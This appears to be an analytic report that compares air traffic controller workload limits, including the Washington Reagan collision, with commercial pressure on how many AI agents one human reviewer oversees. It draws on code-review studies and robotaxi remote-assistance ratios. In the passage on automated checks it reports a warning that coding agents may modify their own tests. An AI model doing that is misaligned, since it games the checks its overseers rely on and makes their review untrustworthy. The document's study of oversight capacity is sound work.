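| Serious incidents in air traffic management | Change in number, 2019 to 2023 | Approximate change per flight |
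|---|---|---|
| Operational, such as lost separation | −4.7% | +4% |
| Technical, such as equipment failure | −25.6% | −19% |

Equipment seems to have become more reliable while operations did not. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) describes a similar shift in the source of runway collision risk, from technical failure to poor coordination, as traffic and time pressure grow. However, the 4% increase is too small to be strong evidence. Flights were longer on average than before the pandemic, so the increase per flight hour would be smaller and might disappear.

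The EU performance scheme was in force in both 2019 and 2023, so comparing those years can show whether safety changed, but not whether the scheme caused any change.

Figures for all accidents are even less useful here, because they cover every cause, including many unrelated to air traffic control. AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025) reports that European operators had three fatal accidents in 2024, with three deaths in total.

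Because states differ in how readily they report incidents, the Performance Review Commission has begun to look for risk in flight data. In a trial, it searched data from July 2024 for aircraft that came within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Most of these encounters were harmless, for example because the aircraft were already moving apart. In Spanish airspace, a model that accounted for such cases kept 0.8% of the encounters, or about 25 possible safety concerns per 100,000 flight hours.

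The aircraft positions in that trial were 30 seconds apart. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each would close 7.5 nautical miles in that time, so the method can miss a brief loss of separation. The commission does not treat the remaining cases as confirmed losses of separation. One month of data also cannot show a trend.

The commission also counted how often an aircraft's collision avoidance system told the pilots to climb or descend. Between May and December 2024, this happened once every 12,500 flight hours, compared with once every 7,250 in an older EUROCONTROL guide. The commission warns that the two figures may cover different areas and traffic densities and use different methods, so the difference may not reflect an improvement. Many of these instructions are precautionary.

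The commission's risk index scores whole countries by combining reported incidents with traffic, complexity and reporting practices. In 2023 several countries with heavy traffic had low scores, while one with little traffic had a comparatively high one. This gives some reassurance about traffic growth, since heavy traffic evidently does not make airspace unsafe by itself. But a national score averages over hundreds of sectors and thousands of hours, so it could hide a few sectors that regularly carry too much traffic.

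### Studies of the trade-off between safety, capacity and cost

The EU's advisers have studied how some of the scheme's aims conflict, but have paid less attention to safety. In its advice on targets for 2025–2029, the Performance Review Body (2023) said that the EU should consider the links between environment, capacity and cost together, but did not list safety with them. In a study of how delay lengthens flights, the body also remarked that there was little research even on the link between capacity and the environment.

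As with the financial incentives, leaving safety out of a study makes sense only if safety is a fixed requirement. If providers can use up safety margins without breaking a rule, ignoring those margins amounts to assuming that using them up has no downside.

Wangnick is an exception because he measured cost, capacity and the risk of overload from the same records. He found that the cost of extra capacity at Maastricht appeared to grow exponentially as the centre split its airspace into more sectors. Raising the limits of existing sectors does not become more expensive in this way. The financial incentive to raise limits is therefore probably greatest in the densest airspace, where controllers have the least room for error.

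His study did not include incidents, so it cannot show whether the centre's higher traffic per sector made flights less safe. IFATCA admitted in 2017 that the targets had not harmed safety. This is some evidence, because the federation had good reason to publicise any harm, but the admission came before the worst delays.

### The arrival rate at Washington Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided as the jet was about to land at Washington Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, examined how much traffic the airport had agreed to accept.

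American airports have an airport arrival rate, the number of arriving aircraft they can accept in any 60 minutes. It resembles a sector's declared capacity, but the US aviation authority, the FAA, sets it for each runway and type of weather. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these rates for the airport's main runway in good weather, when aircraft land towards the north (runway 1) or the south (runway 19):

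| Direction | Rate at the time of the accident | Rate requested in 2023 | Rate from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway 1 | 36 an hour | 32 | 30 |
| Runway 19 | 32 an hour | 28 | 30 |

The request came from Potomac approach control, which guides arriving flights until they are about five miles from the airport. When the FAA reviewed the rates in 2014, many of the aircraft were small enough to use the airport's shorter runways. The rate had since become less suitable, although no one had increased it. Airlines had switched to larger aircraft, which put more demand on the main runway. Schedules had also grown, and Potomac had no working system for timing arrivals.

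The request failed. The operations manager of the airport's control tower told investigators that district management had called it "too political" and told staff to "stand down on the memo". Elsewhere, the NTSB attributes the phrase "too political" to Potomac's manager, who said the request had gone no higher for that reason. Both accounts come from interviews after the accident, and it is unclear from either whose political objections the managers meant. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had violated its own review process and lost "what could have been an important operational safety improvement".

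The high rate helps explain why the jet was on an unusual approach. Tower controllers wanted arrivals four nautical miles apart so that departures could take off between them. At an approach speed of 140 knots, aircraft with that spacing land 103 seconds apart, or 35 an hour. A rate of 36 therefore left no slack unless some arrivals used another runway. Controllers routinely asked pilots to switch runways, and on the night of the accident one asked the PSA crew to switch to runway 33. The approach to that runway passed very close to a helicopter route.

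An FAA review scheduled before the accident found that only 60% of arrivals were still four miles apart when they reached the runway. The review attributed this to how the FAA calculated the arrival rate, which it said led to over-delivery.

The NTSB did not find that traffic exceeded the declared rate on the night of the collision. Sixteen aircraft arrived in the 33 minutes before it, or about 29 an hour. That rate was below the declared 36, the 32 that Potomac had requested, and the 30 that the FAA later adopted. But nine of the 16 were less than four miles behind the aircraft ahead. A lower hourly rate might have reduced the strain over the years, but by itself it might not have changed what happened in those 33 minutes. Better spacing could have, and Potomac had had equipment for timing arrivals for at least ten years, but nobody had activated it.

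The NTSB found that the probable cause was mainly the position of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to act on warnings about it, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, and the tower team's performance under high workload. It listed an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" only as a contributing factor, together with growing traffic, larger aircraft and airline schedules. It said that these had regularly strained the controllers and "degraded safety over time".

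The findings on workload are more direct. One controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he was responsible for between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had 10 aircraft. About 90 seconds before it, he had seven aeroplanes and five helicopters, which separate positions would have divided between two controllers. The NTSB concluded that the combined position had harmed his performance, and that if the positions had been separate, the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

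The tower was below its target staffing, but enough people were on duty that night to staff the positions separately. Under local procedures, the positions should normally have been separate on weekdays until 21:30, but staff had separated them for only about 80 minutes that day. The tower had also dropped its requirement to record when and why supervisors combined them, which the NTSB thought made supervisors less likely to consider the risk.

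The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours, which probably made them less alert. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in which people took longer to notice complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on task. A limit on traffic can fail when the person who should ask for or offer help no longer notices how busy things are.

Controllers at the airport had filed 520 voluntary safety reports between January 2011 and August 2023, about 40 a year, and said they felt comfortable doing so. Yet the FAA did not identify the risk of a collision through its safety processes. When staff tried to get the arrival rate reduced, managers often resisted or did not reply. Controllers adopted what the NTSB calls a "make it work" mindset and relied on workarounds, including the switch to runway 33.

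The case is good evidence that an organisation can keep a traffic limit too high after its own staff have asked for a lower one, and that controllers then handle the extra traffic in ways that create new risks. It is weaker evidence about performance targets, because the FAA is a government agency outside the EU scheme and the NTSB did not mention a delay target or a financial incentive in any of its findings. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to reassess the arrival rate and to limit airline operations in each half hour, because airlines had been bunching their flights within the hourly limits.

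### Why the question is hard to settle

Four years without an accident is only weak evidence that safety has not declined. Suppose air traffic management contributes to an average of one accident in Europe every five years. The chance of having none in four years would then be 45%, and it would still be 20% if the risk doubled. Traffic was also far below normal in 2020 and 2021, which made an accident less likely regardless of what providers did.

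Serious incidents are more common, but a moderate effect could still go undetected. If pressure on providers increased the number of high-workload incidents by half, from 16 a year to 24, and nothing else changed, the total number of serious en-route incidents would rise from 97 to 105. A researcher would need about 25 years of data from before the change and 25 from after it to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing that increase from normal variation. A 50% increase in the total would be detectable within about a year. The available figures therefore make a dramatic deterioration unlikely but provide little evidence about a moderate one.

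Changes in reporting make incident statistics even harder to interpret. If the true number of incidents fell by 5% while the share that staff reported rose from 50% to 60%, the number of reports would rise by 14%. Safety would appear to have worsened, although the fall in incidents and the increase in reporting are both improvements.

Comparisons between sectors can mislead. Providers declare high capacities where traffic is simple, so the sectors with the highest capacities may well have the fewest incidents. A centre may also lower a sector's capacity because of an incident, which would make low capacities look dangerous. Providers often raise capacities when they introduce new equipment or routes. If incidents then stay level, the increase may have been harmless, or it may have offset a safety gain from these changes.

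The EU's incentive formula offers a way to avoid some of these problems. If financial pressure raises limits, they should rise more at providers still on the sliding scale than at those that have reached the maximum penalty, especially late in the year. Time that sectors spend above a fixed traffic level would be a better measure than accidents, because every sector produces this data daily. Wangnick notes that the Network Manager already holds the necessary records of flights and open sectors for other centres.

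To link that load to safety risk, investigators would also have to record the controller's workload in every serious incident, rather than in about a quarter of them. Detecting a 50% rise in high-workload incidents would then take roughly five years of data on each side of the comparison, instead of 25.

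## Commercial pressure on the number of AI agents per reviewer

A company that runs AI agents decides how much of their work one person has to check. The history of declared capacity suggests an argument that the company will end up asking too much of that person:

1. One person can supervise only so many agents before the checking gets worse.
2. The organisation that sets the limit gains from raising it.
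3. It measures and rewards output, but not the quality of supervision.
4. Failures of supervision are rare, come late or harm somebody else.
5. So the limit will drift above what is safe unless something resists.

Even if all four premises hold, they only make it likely that the limit will rise. A company that starts with two agents per reviewer when ten would be safe could raise its limit for years without harm. The argument also needs a reason why the limit would keep rising past the point where it becomes dangerous.

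Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from software development, where agents write code and people review it, and from driverless taxis, which can request help from remote staff. The software studies mostly count code changes per reviewer rather than agents per reviewer.

### Whether checking gets worse as the load grows

In air traffic control, workload limits the number of flights, and EUROCONTROL uses a limit of 42 minutes of recorded work an hour in its simulation. The same calculation can be applied to AI agents. Suppose each agent needs a decision every half hour and the reviewer takes four minutes to make it. Each agent then requires eight minutes of work an hour, so a reviewer with the same 42-minute limit can supervise five. Ten agents would require 80 minutes an hour, so the reviewer would have to spend about half as long on each decision or keep agents waiting.

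*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, measured how many agents people felt comfortable supervising. Comfort is a poor substitute for accuracy, because overlooking an error does not make a person less comfortable. A direct test would instead give people different numbers of agents and count the errors they miss.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what reviewers do when their load grows. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that its author submits for approval, and merging adds it to the shared code.

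| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the totals cover the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

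Reviewers thus seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and most of the extra work got less of it. Reviewers may still have read the changes they didn't comment on, since a good change may need no comment. They also did not approve AI's work more readily than their colleagues' work. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

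*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in public software projects by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

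Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, though they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments is weaker support than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to say than one who asks for corrections. The study also tracks experience rather than workload, and reviewers might relax as they get used to an agent even if they supervised only one.

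In the interviews and survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers worried that their reviews were shallow, and one said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

It is therefore fairly clear that a heavier load makes review less thorough, but much less clear how many more errors get through. The number of agents a reviewer can safely supervise also changes over time. If better agents need a decision only once an hour, the reviewer in the example can supervise ten of them with no extra work, just as better displays let controllers handle more flights. The reviewer then depends more on the agents to recognise when they need help.

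### Who sets the limit and what they gain

An air traffic provider declares its own capacity and can earn a bonus when declaring more capacity reduces delay. A software company has even more discretion, because it does not have to declare a limit. Without one, the load on each reviewer depends only on the agents' output and the number of reviewers.

Some companies push hard for output. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. Infobae reported in October 2026, from a securities filing, that the code contributed per engineer each day at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, and that its model Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that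 its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Both companies' figures show how fast the work that needs checking can grow, but they are not evidence that anyone checks it badly.

A software company also has a reason for caution that an air traffic provider lacks. In air traffic, airlines bear most of the cost of delay and passengers bear the risk of a collision. A software company that raises its limit on AI agents per reviewer receives the gains itself, but it may also lose customers if it ships faulty code and the faults come to light.

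The output target may also matter less than it seems. He and colleagues found that pull requests per developer rose by only about 10% across the company after the target, excluding the increase linked to each developer's own use of AI. The target probably encouraged many developers to start using AI, but the tools would have increased reviewers' work even without it. Growth in demand and pressure from management are as hard to separate in software as in air traffic control.

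### Remote staff and driverless cars

Rules for driverless taxis come closest to a published limit on how many machines one person may supervise. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety officers if the city government approves and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. The officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency.

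Less than two years later, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI planned for ten times as many vehicles per person. In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief executive James Peng told investors he was confident that one remote assistant could monitor 30 vehicles by the end of the year. He presented this as a way to cut costs, along with cheaper insurance. Pony's assistants may not be "safety officers" in the ministry's sense, so the higher ratio would not necessarily break the rule.

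The website Human Progress (2026) says that China has since loosened its ratio, and attributes the original ratio partly to concern for taxi drivers' jobs. If that is right, the ratio was never purely a safety limit, and a higher one is not necessarily less safe.

Pony aims to have 3,500 vehicles by the end of 2026. With all of them on the road, it would need about 1,167 people on duty if each handled three vehicles, 117 if each handled thirty, and 58 if each handled sixty. Going from three to thirty would cut about 1,050 people from every shift, but doubling the ratio again would cut only about 58 more. For a fleet of fixed size, the financial pressure to raise the ratio should therefore weaken as the ratio rises. The pressure does not weaken in this way for a software company with unlimited work for its agents, because each additional agent adds output.

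| Organisation | Vehicles per person | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Ministry of Transport, 2023 | 3 | maximum for each remote safety officer |
| Pony AI, 2025 | 30 | company's expectation for the end of 2025 |
| Waymo, 2026 | about 43 | whole fleet divided by staff on duty |

Waymo, the largest American operator in this table, reports in *Advice, Not Control* (2026) that about 70 human remote agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The last row is based on these numbers. A vehicle that is unsure what to do sends a request, and a free agent typically spends a few seconds on it before taking the next. Because no agent watches a fixed group of vehicles, and some vehicles are always parked or charging, the ratio is not a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

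The workload of those 70 people depends on how often the vehicles request help. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each person on duty. If every ride led to one 30-second request, each person would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. With three such requests per ride, that would rise to 51 minutes, well over EUROCONTROL's threshold. Waymo does not publish the actual request rate, so it is unclear whether 70 people are enough.

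In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked driverless vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene and how many vehicles each operator handles. Seven companies replied, including Waymo and the driverless truck maker Aurora (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratios of operators to vehicles, saying competitors could learn from them. Airlines know the declared capacity that delays their flights, but passengers and other road users cannot see how many vehicles a robotaxi company assigns to each operator.

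In public, the companies talk mostly about what remote staff do and say little about how many vehicles each person covers. They stress that staff give advice while the vehicle drives itself, although Tesla also lets its staff drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Aurora says it "led the charge" in an industry consortium to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. The distinction matters for safety because a vehicle that can pull over by itself does not need an instant answer. It also helps the companies commercially, since a strict staffing ratio is harder to justify for advisers than for drivers.

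Bad advice from remote workers can still be dangerous. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. There is no indication in that account that the worker was overloaded. Markey wants clear safety benchmarks for remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

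### What companies measure and reward

The EU pays air traffic service providers for low delay but offers no bonus for safety. The software company's target, the number of merged pull requests, had a similar gap. It measured the increase in output but not the shift from human to software review. An engineer who spent an afternoon reviewing a colleague's difficult change would add nothing to their own count, but might have added several pull requests by directing agents instead.

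He and colleagues calculated the fall in human review from records the company already kept, so managers could have put it on the same chart as output. Robotaxi companies do check the quality of supervision. Waymo assesses its remote staff on correctness as well as handling time, and had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. These checks are evidence against the claim that companies measure only output, though measuring handling time also rewards staff for working quickly.

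Companies could also measure the effect of workload far more easily than air traffic providers can. They could plant known errors in agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 80% at one workload and 60% at a heavier one, about 80 planted errors at each workload would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A comparable test on Europe's air traffic incidents would take decades with the present records. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may take more care, but a company could have a useful answer within weeks.

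Whether a company would act on a measure of review quality depends on who gets credit for output and who gets blamed for errors. If the measure had no consequences, it would resemble the EU's safety management score, which does not limit declared air traffic capacity.

### When failures appear and who bears them

An unsafe declared capacity can go unnoticed for years because accidents are rare, but faulty code usually becomes apparent much sooner. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have risen if review had become dangerously thin. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

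This is the best evidence against the argument from precedent. The load per reviewer doubled and the share of changes with human comments nearly halved, but the obvious signs of trouble did not appear. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary, or the software reviewers made up for the drop in human comments.

The researchers interpret this result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts reflect only the errors that somebody notices, and they don't capture outages or code that works but is hard to maintain. A growing volume of harmless changes can also keep the revert percentage down. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, though more slowly than pull requests.

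Results are similarly mixed in a larger data set. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, while bug counts rose by 9%. If these figures cover the same work, there were about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, even though the average pull request was two and a half times as large. That would mean either that quality improved a great deal or that many bugs have not yet been found.

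Some harms probably appear late. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. A reviewer who approves code that nobody understands may cause no visible failure until someone has to change it.

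With driverless cars, other road users bear part of the risk, and many cars may fail at once. *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that nearly 100 Baidu robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 after a system failure. Suppose 100 stalled vehicles each needed five minutes of a remote worker's time. With one worker for every three vehicles, helping them all would take about 15 minutes, but with one for every thirty it would take about two and a half hours. A ratio that works well when vehicles need help independently can therefore cause long delays when one fault stops them all.

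The same could happen with AI agents that run on the same model, since a single flaw could send all of them to their reviewers at once. Regulators reacted to the Wuhan failure with a pause, and Chinese executives asked for targeted safety rules like those in aviation. But Pony and its rival WeRide kept expanding their fleets.

### Pausing, undoing and automating the checks

Stopping an agent is much easier than stopping an aircraft. A company can suspend most software agents in the middle of a task, and they use no fuel while they wait. A reviewer who feels overwhelmed could pause half of their agents, which would only delay the work.

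At least one robotaxi company limits demand in this way. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if necessary it makes fewer vehicles available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This closely resembles a flow regulation, but Zoox decides for itself when its staff are too busy, and it loses fares when it withdraws vehicles.

Much of what agents do can also be undone. Pony's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said in Pony AI's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that a coding agent can try, fail and fix its errors several times, whereas a driving system has to be right the first time. If reviewers can easily reverse mistakes, it makes sense to let each of them supervise more agents and accept that they will miss more. But an agent may also do things that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing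 private data. A sensible limit on agents per reviewer would therefore depend on what the agents are allowed to do.

Software can do part of the checking. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers who supervise coding agents hand over review to software more than any other part of their work. Some still look at the result themselves after several rounds of automated review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors." *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reported that some teams had stopped reading every line of code and checked plans and system diagrams instead. One team used agents to detect when another agent had departed from its plan.

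In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that requiring people to review whatever agents write is a dead end that neither scales nor gives meaningful assurance. If he is right, the number of agents per reviewer hardly matters for software safety, because human reviewers were no longer contributing much to it.

Automated checks can justify a higher limit on the number of agents per reviewer, but how much higher depends on which errors the checks catch. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers increased code size and complexity more than adopted suggestions from people did. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that coding agents may modify their own tests, which would undermine one of the main automated checks. If the agent that reviews the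 code runs on the same model as the agent that wrote it, both may overlook the same mistake. A company that wants more output has a reason to be optimistic about which errors the checks will catch.

### Safeguards that agent supervision lacks

The number of agents is a much rougher measure of a reviewer's work than flights per hour is of a controller's, because one agent may correct a spelling mistake while another rewrites a payment system. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* reports that a developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

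The reliability of agents varies just as widely between tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. A reviewer who checks ten results would expect about two failures in the first kind of work and seven or eight in the second. Agents can also start other agents, so a reviewer who officially supervises one may be responsible for the output of twenty, even if the company keeps to its limit on agents per reviewer.

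A better limit might be based on the minutes of attention that agents' work requires, as in EUROCONTROL's simulation for flights. That would be harder than in air traffic control, where the tasks are fairly standard and have changed slowly. A company would have to remeasure review times whenever it introduced a new model or gave its agents new work.

Air traffic controllers are also in a stronger position to object than software reviewers. They are licensed, hard to replace and able to call for restrictions on traffic, and their unions take part in European policy. A software reviewer is usually an ordinary employee whose manager may be responsible for the output target. If the reviewer is slow, colleagues complain. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, who could produce five pull requests a day, said the review process "holds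 me back".

Outside supervision is also patchy. According to Markey's office, the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance to driverless vehicles. California tightened its oversight in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and Zoox says it follows the state's training requirements for remote staff. Otherwise, companies set their own working conditions, which vary widely. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. EU law also lets air traffic providers set their controllers' hours, but requires them to consult the controllers.

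For ordinary business software, often no authority would ask how many agents one person supervises. Customers, insurers and courts may punish poor review, but only after something has gone wrong and someone has traced the cause.

### Overload, queues or less review

In Europe, delay and traffic per controller hour both rose, even though providers could have removed much of the delay by raising declared capacities further. If AI review follows the same pattern, queues for review will be long and the load on each reviewer will rise gradually, but the limit on agents per reviewer will not suddenly collapse.

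Review queues have formed. In the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. At the company with the output target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merging.

Review queues are harder to manage than those in air traffic control, where demand falls every night and the backlog clears. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 changes a day and the agents produce 25. After 20 working days, 100 changes are waiting, which is a week's work, and the queue will keep growing until someone pauses the agents, adds reviewers or speeds up the checks. Spending 19 minutes on each change instead of 24 would remove the daily shortfall at once, which makes it tempting in the same way as raising declared capacity.

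Software companies can also let changes go ahead without a human reviewer, whereas air traffic providers need a controller for every flight in controlled airspace. He and colleagues found that the company kept up mainly by letting work bypass human review, and that late in the study it began to let software approve some changes. If the reviewer in the example still checks 20 changes a day while the agents' output rises to 40, the reviewer's load stays the same but half of the changes go ahead without review. An agents-per-reviewer limit would not reflect this if it counted only the agents that still have a reviewer.

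Commercial pressure may therefore reduce the share of work that anyone reviews more than it overloads reviewers. That could be safe if the company exempts trivial changes and its automated checks are good. It could also be worse than overload, because overloaded reviewers can complain about their workload.

What a company's agents do while they wait for a reviewer largely determines which of these outcomes it gets. If they must stop until a person approves, a shortage of reviewers will produce a visible queue that managers will hear about. The same shortage may cause no delay if the agents can carry on. Waymo says that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before a remote worker has answered. This makes the service less dependent on remote staff, but a staff shortage could also be hard to detect from how well the traffic flows.
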